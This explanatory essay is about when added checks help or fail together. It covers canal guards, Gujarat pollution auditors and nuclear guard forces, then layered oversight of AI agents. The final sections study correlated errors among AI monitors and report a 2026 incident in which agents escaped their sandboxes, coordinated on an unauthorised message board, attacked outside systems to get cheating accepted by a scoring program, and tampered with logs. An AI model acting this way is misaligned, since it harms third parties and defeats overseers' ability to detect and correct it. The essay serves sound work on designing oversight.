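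Even this result could make two checks look like complements when they do the same job. Suppose that guards and neighbours each independently catch 40% of thefts, and that every thief they catch pays a fine of twice what he stole. Together they catch 64% of thefts, so theft loses money on average. If either check is suspended, the other catches only 40%, and theft becomes profitable. The researcher would therefore have to measure how much each check catches before suspending either one.

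As with the case histories, the researcher would also need records that separate copied thefts from independent ones. Only some villages should hear about the suspension, since Olken's results suggest that what people expect can matter as much as what the guards do.

Few villages would agree to risk their canal for such a test. A laboratory game could test the same idea more safely, though with smaller stakes and among people who won't have to live with each other afterwards. Researchers could also look for accidental interruptions, such as a guard's illness or a gap in funding, in places that kept weekly records of violations. The cause of the interruption would have to be unrelated to the temptation to steal. A guard leaving his post in a drought to save his own crops would not be a good test, because the drought would also give others more reason to steal water.

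## When added checks fail together or weaken each other

If a drought makes one canal guard leave his post to save his crops, it will probably make the other guard leave too. The village hired the second guard as a backup, but it loses both in the same week, when farmers are most tempted to steal water.

Adding a check can also change how people behave. A guard may relax once he has a colleague, and a farmer who used to hold back for his neighbours' sake may start weighing his chances of being caught by a new inspector.

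### What a shared cause costs

Two checks are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other will fail. By Landau's arithmetic, two independent guards who each miss 10% of thefts will together miss only 1%.

Suppose instead that a fifth of each guard's misses happen in thick fog, when neither can see the canal. Fog hides 2% of all thefts from both guards, and each misses another 8% for reasons of his own. The share that both miss is about

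0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0264

or 2.64%, more than two and a half times the figure for independent guards. If you learn that one guard missed a theft, the chance that the other missed it too is now about 26% instead of 10%. Fog is a common cause, a single event that disables several checks at once.

| Guards | Thefts they all miss if independent | Thefts they all miss if a fifth of misses are due to fog |
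|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

Guards alone will always miss at least 2% of thefts, however many the village hires. Adding a check that works in fog can lower that figure, even if the check is a poor one. Suppose a farmer who lives by the canal notices half of all thefts by the sound of the water. If he joins the first two guards, the village misses 1.32% of thefts, which is less than it would miss with a hundred guards and no farmer.

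The 2% figure also assumes that thieves ignore the weather. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a short article on nuclear security, points out that security systems face intelligent people rather than random hazards, and that an attacker may think of something the designers didn't. If half of the thieves learn to wait for fog, the guards will miss at least half of all thefts, even though fog is no more common than before.

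Redundant parts can fail from a common cause if engineers put them in the same place. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of a DC-10 airliner with three redundant hydraulic lines. An accident destroyed the part of the fuselage that held all three, and the crew lost all their hydraulics. Checks can likewise fail together if they share an employer or a source of income.

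### Auditors and the plants that paid them

The best evidence on pay as a common cause of failure comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court ordered highly polluting factories to submit yearly independent environmental audits because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the factory and the state's pollution control board.

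The scheme's rules included several safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. But factories still paid for their own audits. They reported paying about $480 for each one, while a proper audit cost around $800 at a typical textile plant, so auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

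Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the board in 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of about $900 per factory.
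- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the factories that had carried on as before. The auditors there had reported 93% of readings for soot and other airborne particles as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% of readings above it. The auditors had also reported figures just under the limit unusually often, which suggests they were making up numbers that would not attract attention.

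| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the colleges found about 56% of readings within the limits at factories under the old system, while auditors had reported about 84%. So the auditors failed to report at least 65% of the readings that broke a limit. If their errors had been independent, a second auditor at each factory would have cut that share to about 42%. But the factory would have chosen and paid the second auditor too, so both auditors would probably have missed much the same violations.

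The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the reformed one. The system evidently mattered more than the honesty of particular auditors. The threat to strike off dishonest firms was meant to replace them with new ones, but the new firms would have had the same reason to lie.

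Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much the repeat measurements contributed. They argue that each part needed the others. An auditor could pocket the higher pay if nobody checked his work, and even with checks, he would still have a reason to be lenient if he wanted the factory to hire him again.

Two less certain findings suggest that the checks on auditors mattered. Reported pollution rose sharply at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently rechecked one of the auditors' clients.

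The colleges were well placed to check the auditors because their own certificates covered a different class of factory, so they could never compete for the auditors' work. They repeated only a fifth of the measurements, too few to replace the audits, but their checks gave the auditors a reason to do the other four-fifths properly. In the Ethiopian forest trial, government inspectors likewise gave village patrols a reason to do their work properly.

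In response, factories' average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water, although a few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference. The share of readings within the limits did not rise significantly, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The board's penalties may explain why better auditing deterred these factories but made little difference to the others. The board threatened closure or cut off a factory's power or water in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

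### Sagan's argument about guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards and patrols at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) argued that leaders want to be seen acting after a disaster, and that hiring guards is the simplest and most tempting response. He warned that extra guards could make a facility less secure in three ways.

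One problem with redundancy is what Sagan called a common-mode error, a fault that makes all the components fail. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), which simulates Sagan's argument, describes his example of aircraft engines. An aircraft with four engines is less likely than one with two to lose all its engines, but it is more likely to have one catch fire, and a fire can destroy the whole aircraft.

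The equivalent at a nuclear plant is a guard who works for terrorists. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry. It also quotes a senior Russian nuclear security manager who called guards "the most dangerous internal adversaries".

This risk can outweigh the benefit of more guards. As an invented example, suppose each honest guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor, and a single traitor can let the attackers in. With *n* guards, the chance of stopping an attack is 0.99ⁿ × (1 − 0.25ⁿ). That is 74% for one guard, 92% for two and 96% for four, but only 90% for ten, because each guard after the fourth adds more risk of treachery than protection.

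Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the job. Norman illustrates it with Genesis, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews, and Norman suspects they missed the fault partly because there were so many of them. This is only a guess, since even diligent reviewers could have missed it if they had all relied on the same faulty drawing.

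The remaining mechanism is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel safer. Norman thinks that drivers go faster when they have seat belts, and that operators will push a machine past its first safety limit because they expect a backup to catch any problem. A nuclear agency might open more sites once it has more guards. The extra risk can cancel out the gain in safety, but unlike treachery and shirking, it usually brings some benefit, such as a quicker journey or more electricity.

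### How quickly guards slacken

Bunn agreed that guards are not like spare machine parts, and he added reasons why a bigger force might be worse. A company told to have more guards on duty may make its existing guards work longer hours, hire people after hurried background checks, or hold down wages. Interviews with guards and other sources gave some evidence that all of this was happening at American nuclear power plants after regulators ordered tighter security.

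But Bunn objected that Sagan's calculations on shirking depended on an arbitrary assumption. Sagan supposed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so that it reaches zero with six guards. Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a percentage of its current level. He also suggested that a lone guard at a large site might be almost useless, and that guards might become more effective as the force grew, at least up to ten.

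The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job under each assumption.

| Guards | Each new guard takes off 15 points | Each new guard takes off 15% | Each new guard takes off 5% | Lone guard 10% effective, each new guard adds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

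The best number of guards is two in Sagan's version and five if each new guard takes off 15%. In the other two versions, adding guards never does harm over this range. Nobody had published data that could settle which version is closest to the truth, and Bunn expected the answer to vary between sites and countries. He thought Sagan's version unlikely, though, because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't find that everyone stops working.

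Bunn also saw ways a larger guard force could help. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. They would be more likely to stay and fight if they had enough colleagues to win. A larger force is also less vulnerable to a traitor. If five guards faced three attackers, one turncoat among the guards could lose them the fight, but one among 20 should make little difference. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody does a critical job alone.

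In the example of the traitor who lets attackers in, a two-person rule greatly reduces the risk. If it takes two traitors on the same shift to open the gate, and each guard has a 1% chance of being one, both guards in a given pair will be traitors one time in 10,000. That figure is right only if the two guards are independent, and two brothers or two men recruited by the same smuggler are not. The detectives in the Japanese villages rode in pairs for a similar reason, although the abuses McKean recorded show that partners can collude.

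### Ghaffarzadegan's simulation

Ghaffarzadegan turned Sagan's three mechanisms into a computer model and found support for two of them. Common-mode error made security fall as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted guards and worsened the damage from common-mode error, because managers hired more people to make up for the shirking. Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire, but it led managers to keep opening new sites until security had no margin left and even weak terrorists eventually became dangerous.

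An earlier conference version of the model shows how much the finding that hiring backfires depends on the model's assumptions. Ghaffarzadegan started with eight guards at two facilities that needed ten in total, and with enough supervisors to control ten. Managers kept hiring as long as security seemed too low. If the force grew 20% beyond what the supervisors could handle, each guard's chance of being an infiltrator rose from 0.05% to 1%. With 12 guards, the average number of infiltrators would be 0.12, and in the model, that is enough to more than double the terrorists' strength.

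Shirking has a milder but still substantial effect. Ten guards work at full effectiveness, but 12 work at 70%, so they do the work of only 8.4. Effectiveness keeps falling as guards are added, but never below 55%, so a large enough force makes up the loss. It takes between 17 and 18 guards to do the work of the original ten. Ghaffarzadegan therefore describes the effect as inefficiency, but a manager who hires only two extra guards has made the facilities less secure.

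A simulation like this can show that Sagan's argument is consistent and which parts of it matter most if the assumptions are right, but it can't show how often guards really turn traitor or relax. Its practical suggestion, to increase supervision along with the number of guards, is still sensible. When Ghaffarzadegan did this in the simulation, hiring raised security to the desired level and kept it there. In a canal village, this would mean that the syndic shouldn't hire more ditch-riders than he and the waiting farmers can watch.

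### Leaving the work to another agency

Two conscientious agencies can both shirk a shared task if each decides that its time is better spent on something the other isn't doing. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticised earlier work on redundancy for treating agencies' behaviour as fixed. In his model, a politician decides how many agencies should handle a task, and the agencies then choose how hard to work or which policy to follow, knowing that the others are there. Their goals may also differ from the politician's.

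A simple game, not taken from Ting, shows how adding a second inspector can reduce protection. Suppose an inspector loses 2 by spending a day at the canal and 10 in reputation if nobody inspects it. A lone inspector will go every day. If there are two, each would prefer the other to go. Unless they coordinate, the only stable outcome in which both behave alike is for each to stay at home independently on a random 20% of days. An inspector who stays at home then loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, the same as by going. Both will be at home on 4% of days, so the village has less protection than with one inspector.

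With five inspectors, each stays home about 67% of the time, and nobody inspects the canal on 13% of days. A rota solves the problem because everyone then knows who is at fault if nobody goes. Some of the Japanese villages had all eligible men take turns on patrol.

In the United States Congress, the House and the Senate each have an agriculture committee that oversees the Department of Agriculture, so either committee can leave the tedious work to the other. Even when one finds a problem, both chambers have to agree before Congress can pass a law to rein in the department.

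Having several agencies can still help if they have different loyalties. An inspector who is friendly with the upstream farmers may ignore their thefts, but one who is friendly with the downstream farmers has good reason to report them. Ting's model allows for both this benefit and the danger that agencies will rely on each other. A village choosing a second inspector therefore has a reason to pick someone from the other end of the canal.

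### When outside enforcement displaces restraint

An extra check can also weaken the self-restraint of the people it monitors. In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999) began by observing that regulations usually assume people are purely self-interested. Experiments show that most people balance their own interests with the group's.

The three economists tested what happens to that balance in three Colombian villages. According to EconPort's *A Crowding out Experiment in Rural Colombia*, most participants had less than six years of schooling, and about half were between 30 and 50 years old. Each had to decide how much time to spend collecting firewood from a nearby forest. They knew that cutting wood would cause erosion and worsen the local water. In the coastal villages, where people cut mangroves, they knew it would also reduce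 the number of fish. A table showed them how much they would earn from each choice.

Some participants then faced an outside rule with weak enforcement. Cardenas and colleagues found that the rule clearly did not make everyone better off. Standard theory predicts that it should have, because even a small risk of a penalty gives a selfish person some reason to cut less wood. But people who faced the rule made more self-interested choices, which cancelled out the benefit of the penalty.

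Weak enforcement is especially risky because it can tempt more people to break a rule than it deters. Suppose 20 people in a village of 100 are tempted to break a rule, while the other 80 keep it out of concern for their neighbours. A weak inspector deters a quarter of those who are tempted, so the number of violators falls from 20 to 15. But if his arrival makes seven of the 80 think only of themselves, 27 people are tempted and about 20 break the rule, as many as before he came. If ten change their attitude, there are more violators than before.

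A strong inspector who deters 90% of those tempted carries no such risk. Even if all 80 stopped caring about their neighbours, only ten people in the village would break the rule. He could still do harm if he later left, because fear of him would have been everyone's only reason to hold back.

Harsh penalties may not help, however. In a laboratory experiment on shared resources published in 1999, Beckenkamp and Ostmann found that medium penalties reduced overuse, but higher ones could increase it, perhaps because participants thought them unfair.

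It is hard to tell how far the Colombian result applies to real enforcement. The participants made their living from resources like the one in the game, which makes their choices more informative than those of university students, but the regulation was new to them that day. In the Ethiopian trial, which ran for more than two years, ordinary members patrolled more after government inspectors started threatening to dismiss bad leaders. The inspectors judged leaders on how well the group protected its forest, which may be why members did not treat inspection as a substitute for their own efforts.

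The experiment is also less of a problem for Ostrom than it might seem. The users she studied hired their own guards and set their own fines, so a new guard would have been a sign that their neighbours were serious about keeping their promises. An inspector from the capital is not a sign of this, especially if he comes only once a year.

### Too many overseers

Inspections also take up the time of the people being inspected. Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied public-private partnerships in China, in which companies build or run things such as roads for the government. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, they found that contractors spent more on complying with regulations where there was more redundancy among the government bodies involved, though the relationship was not linear.

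Extra oversight can raise a contractor's compliance costs by forcing him to do the job properly, so higher costs alone don't prove that there were too many overseers. Judging whether the oversight was excessive would require comparing the extra cost with the faults the oversight uncovered or prevented.

Added inspection does the most harm when it takes time away from another check. A ditch-rider who patrols eight hours a day might catch 40% of thefts. If three supervisors each ask him for a daily report that takes an hour to write, he has five hours left to patrol. If his catch rate is proportional to his patrol hours, it falls to 25%, and the supervisors would have to make him 60% more effective in those five hours to bring it back to 40%. One report that all three can read would give them the same information in a third of the time.

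People with more rules than they can follow may also start to get round them. Norman calls this the "dedicated worker" problem, because the people who most want to get their work done have the most reason to defeat safeguards that slow them down. They prop open locked doors with waste baskets and write down passwords they can't remember. Norman doubts that training will solve this, since he has seen security professionals do the same. An extra lock adds no protection if everybody props the door open, and it gives managers a false idea of how secure the building is.

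### When another check is worth its cost

The value of another check depends on how many violations it catches that the existing checks all miss. Two guards who both have trouble seeing in fog miss about 26 of every 1,000 thefts. A third guard of the same kind would catch about six of those. A farmer who also misses 10% of thefts, but never because of fog, would catch about 24. If a watcher costs 1,000 a season and each theft caught saves the village 100, the third guard saves about 600 and isn't worth hiring, while the farmer saves about 2,400.

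A little shirking can wipe out the third guard's contribution. If his arrival makes all the guards relax, so that each misses 13% of thefts instead of 10%, and fog still accounts for a fifth of each guard's misses, the three together will miss 2.7%, slightly more than the 2.64% the original two missed. The farmer is worth having even if everybody relaxes this much, because the village would then miss only about 0.5%.

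A new check also helps only if someone can act on what it finds. In Gujarat, accurate audits reduced pollution at factories that the pollution board was prepared to close, but made little difference at those where it would probably have only sent a letter. For the same reason, a village whose only court has more cases than it can hear should spend money on the court rather than on another check.

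The Gujarat reform seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about $1,300 per factory, including what factories spent on pollution equipment, and the benefit of cleaner air and water at about $7,300. They call these figures tentative because the estimate of pollution's harm comes from other settings and the costs leave out running the new equipment. They also measured only two years of results. Over a longer period, the colleges might start to collude with the auditors, and the board would need a way to check the colleges.

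Most organisations have no such figures, but they can test whether their checks fail together. American nuclear facilities hold mock attacks with harmless weapons similar to those used in laser tag. Bunn recommended using the results to measure how the size of a guard force affects its performance. He wanted independent teams to design the tests, because guards are unlikely to look seriously for signs of their own shirking. Guards know when a test is taking place, so they are probably more alert than usual.

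A village could stage thefts without telling its guards and record which ones each guard noticed. Out of 1,000 staged thefts, about ten would get past both guards if they were independent and each missed 10%, compared with about 26 if they had the fog problem. Some of the thefts would have to happen in fog, because otherwise guards with the fog problem would appear to be independent.

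## Layered oversight of AI systems

An AI agent is a program built around a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that carries out a task in many steps, for example by running code or sending messages. A company running thousands of agents has much the same problem as the canal village, since a few of them may break the rules. Unlike the village, the company also makes the agents it has to watch.

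Developers can use five kinds of safeguard with an agent. Training makes the agent less likely to attempt something forbidden. Developers also block its access to most systems, often by running it in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Automated monitors, many of them language models themselves, check its actions for signs of trouble. People review what the monitors flag, and a person or a program can shut the agent down.

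### Which safeguards can replace each other

Training and access limits are in parallel, because either can prevent harm when the other fails. Monitoring, review and shutdown together form another barrier, but they are in series, so the barrier fails if any one of them fails. For example, if no reviewer reads a warning, operators may not know when to shut the system down.

Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks and, despite their training, attempt something forbidden in 1,000 of them. Access limits block 900 of these attempts. Monitors flag 80% of the remaining 100, reviewers act on 75% of the flags, and the shutdown comes in time in 90% of those cases. Together, these three steps stop 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 54% of the remaining attempts, so 46 succeed.

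| Improvement | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| Monitors flag every attempt | 32.5 |
| Monitors can pause an agent without waiting for a reviewer | 28 |
| Access limits block 950 attempts instead of 900 | 23 |

Letting the monitors pause agents helps more than making the monitors perfect, because it removes a step that could fail. But if they wrongly flag 1% of harmless tasks, they will interrupt about 10,000 of those to stop 72 forbidden ones.

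The figures also hold only if the other safeguards stay just as strong when training fails. But a fault in training could produce an agent that searches for gaps in its sandbox, and the sandbox would then block fewer than nine attempts in ten.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, worry that a market of agents that trade services with each other could develop abilities that none of the agents has. They propose four layers of oversight for the whole market: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. They argue that the layers would be robust enough if their failures were "largely uncorrelated".

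That condition is hard to meet, for some reasons that appear in Tomašev and colleagues' own proposal. The automatic circuit breakers that slow or halt trading, the human overseers, and any later investigators would all rely on the same record of transactions, so a gap in it would affect them all. The researchers also warn that anyone who captured the market's central infrastructure could disable its safeguards or turn them into weapons. They expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed threshold, much as auditors in Gujarat reported pollution just under the limit, and they propose keeping the thresholds hidden and changing them.

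### What a human overseer needs

Human review works only if several conditions all hold. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list three for monitoring an AI system. The overseer must have the right information, notice the important part of it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer must also have the authority and skill to act, and a workable action must exist. If each of these five conditions holds 90% of the time, independently, the overseer succeeds about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

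Two fully independent overseers would together succeed 83% of the time. If they share one screen for information and one switch for stopping the system, they would succeed only 75% of the time. However many people share the screen and switch, they can't succeed more than 81% of the time, because at least one of the two devices will be out of order the other 19%.

Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of human oversight. In their example, a hospital uses AI to read scans. A radiologist corrects a wrong report before it harms a patient. The system's designers watch for a decline in accuracy over many scans and retrain it. A compliance officer can order retraining if patient reports show that the system is breaking the rules. These jobs are mostly complementary, since a designer who studies a month of results can't protect a patient whose scan the radiologist misread on the first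 day.

When they applied their framework to a company that uses AI in hiring, they also found that two people were formally in charge of oversight and that each might leave the responsibility to the other, a problem familiar from Sagan's work on guards. People are also poor at watching for long periods when little happens, which is what reviewing a mostly reliable system involves.

Checks can also fail together when they rely on the same written rules. Kumar and Jha (2026) point out in *The Missing Layer* that access limits, monitors and escalation procedures all need somebody to specify what the agent may do. In their hypothetical example, a financial firm's assistant picks up a fraudster's payment instructions from a news item and includes them in a draft email to a client. The logs record everything, the assistant uses only its permitted tool, and a busy manager approves the draft, but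 nobody had written a rule that news items must not produce advice to clients.

Kumar and Jha want developers to write one machine-readable specification that drives enforcement, testing and escalation. This would prevent the layers from contradicting each other, but as they acknowledge, an error in the specification would spread to every layer. A separate reviewer who asks whether an action is sensible, without consulting the specification, would provide some protection against such errors.

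*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) reports that 82% of documented failures of agents in commercial use crossed more than one of four layers: individual agents, groups of agents, teams of people and agents, and whole fleets. The figure is weak evidence that safeguards usually fail together, because a problem that the next safeguard caught would rarely have been documented as a failure.

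### Whether AI monitors miss the same things

A developer who doesn't trust one AI monitor can add another, perhaps from a different company. The second monitor helps more if the two make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. The first covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the second covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

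Two people who have never met can make the same mistake more often than random choice would predict. If one of three wrong answers attracts 60% of mistakes and the others attract 20% each, two people who are both wrong will give the same answer 44% of the time, compared with 33% if they chose among the wrong answers at random. A monitor that labels actions safe or unsafe can be wrong about each action in only one way, so two such monitors always agree when both are wrong. The important figure for them is how often both are wrong about the same action.

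Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, came closer to testing oversight. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions. Nine judges, including some of the same models, marked the written answers without seeing the correct ones. The researchers also asked the questions in multiple-choice form to measure how much more each model's mistakes overlapped with each judge's than their accuracy alone would predict.

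Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. The correlation averaged 0.84, and it ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller model had scored lower on the multiple-choice questions (41% against 51%).

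Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, even among models from different developers. They could not show why, and they used only multiple-choice tests. If the trend extends to monitoring, AI monitors will become less likely to catch what other monitors miss, while developers rely on them more because agents are becoming harder for people to check.

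### Recent tests of panels

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much a panel of AI judges adds to a single one. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

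Kohli estimated that the nine judges were worth only about 2.2 independent ones, using a formula from survey statistics. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. With *r* at 0.39, even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

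*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models as judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each judge picked the better of two responses. The table shows results for 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for AI judges.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
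| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All of these together | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from different companies but were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Across all six leading models, those from different companies shared almost exactly as many errors as the three Gemini models did with each other. Using a second monitor from a different company is therefore not enough to make it independent of the first.

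Some of the correlation among the best judges may come from wrong answers in RewardBench itself. When the benchmark's answer is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly are marked wrong together, which counts as a shared error. Suppose 3% of its answers are wrong and three judges, each with 92% measured accuracy, make their real mistakes independently. The measured correlation would still be about 0.32, more than half of what Hossain and colleagues found. They found that mislabelled pairs made little difference to the results for their main panel of small models, but those judges were wrong so often that a few bad labels would hardly matter.

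Taken at face value, the figures are a surprising argument for using weak monitors. A small open model's errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with a leading model's errors. The table below gives estimates, based on these correlations, of what happens when a leading judge that is wrong 8% of the time is paired with a second judge.

| Partner | Both wrong | Judges disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model, if independent | 0.6% | 14.7% |
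| Another leading model, as measured | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| Small open model, wrong 34% of the time | 3.6% | 34.8% |

The small model catches more of the leading judge's errors than another leading model does. But human reviewers must settle the disagreements, and more than a third of all cases would now need review. If reviewers have time for only a tenth of them, the extra warnings will go unread.

The way a developer combines monitors also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote discards a correct warning if only one monitor raises it. Letting any monitor raise the alarm keeps that warning but also lets through every false alarm.

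None of these studies had models monitor an agent at work. Monitors looking for a forbidden action may have clearer evidence than judges comparing two essays, so the monitors' errors might overlap less. But a monitor may be closely related to the agent it watches, and the results of Goel and colleagues suggest that such a monitor would be too lenient.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several layers of oversight failed at OpenAI while it was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

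OpenAI let three outside investigators work on its premises for six days. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could get it to accept cheating.

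| Safeguard | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Training | The models acted against the goals of the tasks OpenAI had given them |
| Limits on access | Agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages and reached the internet |
| Automated monitors | OpenAI's usual production guardrails did not stop the agents |
| Human review | OpenAI missed some early warning signs and failed to act on others |
| Shutdown | The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until July 20 |

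OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe, and the company says the models were operating under reduced safeguards. The monitors may therefore have been absent rather than faulty. If so, the incident shows what happens when a developer removes a layer of oversight, but it doesn't show how reliable that layer is. OpenAI also reached its conclusion about the guardrails after the incident, when it knew what they needed to detect.

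Human reviewers had more than one chance to catch the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs, weeks before the breach, that models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. As at Kirindi Oya, where reports of water theft went unanswered, extra monitors would have helped only if someone had been ready to act on what they found.

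Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before the developer, OpenAI, understood what had happened, and disclosed it on July 16. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI's investigation later led it to ask for some credentials to be cancelled. OpenAI then learned that the credentials had already been cancelled and that its agents were responsible for the attack.

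Hugging Face was a useful check for the same reason as the next farmer in line at Valencia. It had its own systems, did not depend on OpenAI's alarms and had a strong interest in keeping intruders out. But a victim can usually raise the alarm only after an attack has begun, and when agents break a rule without hurting anyone outside the company, there is no outside victim to report it.

OpenAI's repair plan covers every layer, with tighter network protections, more confinement, better alerts, changes to training, and monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It also centralizes incident response. That should make it clearer who has to act on a warning, although a central team that receives too many warnings could become a single point of failure.

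Greenblatt, one of the investigators, adds that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to make the scoring program accept cheating. Most of the other safeguards depend on logs, since monitors read them, reviewers rely on them and investigators use them to reconstruct events. A separate copy that agents can't reach would protect all three.

### Contagion or a common cause

This many agents may have broken the rules because rule-breaking spread from one to another, as Ostrom feared it would among users. Or they may all have done so for a shared reason, such as a fault in their training, and would have broken the rules even without any contact with each other.

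The message board is the best evidence that rule-breaking spread between agents. Agents that were supposed to work alone could see what others were doing and build on it, and Greenblatt reports that they developed a general method of cheating within four hours. But participation was far from universal, and about 500 agents stayed out of the attack. The forum version of the investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, quotes an agent that called another's activity malicious and declined to take part.

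However, OpenAI says one internal research model was the main driver of the incident, which suggests a common cause. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) also reports that the behaviour began more than two months before the attack. OpenAI concluded that alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions, had failed as much as security had. The refusals don't rule out a common cause, because copies of one model can act differently when given different tasks or messages.

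The explanations can also work together. If each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking out unprompted, there is a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 will do so. A message board can then turn one breakout into hundreds. In Granovetter's threshold model, similar copies make this worse. If every agent would join after seeing ten others break the rules, and a dozen start on their own, all 1,200 end up taking part. In a more varied group, the spread might stop early. Since about 500 agents did not take part, either the agents' thresholds varied or many of them never saw enough of the rule-breaking to join.

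The spread of rule-breaking in this case may also have had little to do with agents feeling that it was permitted. A farmer who sees a theft learns that others are cheating, but he already knew how to open a gate, whereas an agent that reads another's message may learn how to do something it couldn't do before. Blocking messages would prevent both kinds of spread, while punishing the first offender in view of the others would mainly deter agents that would break rules because they saw others do it.

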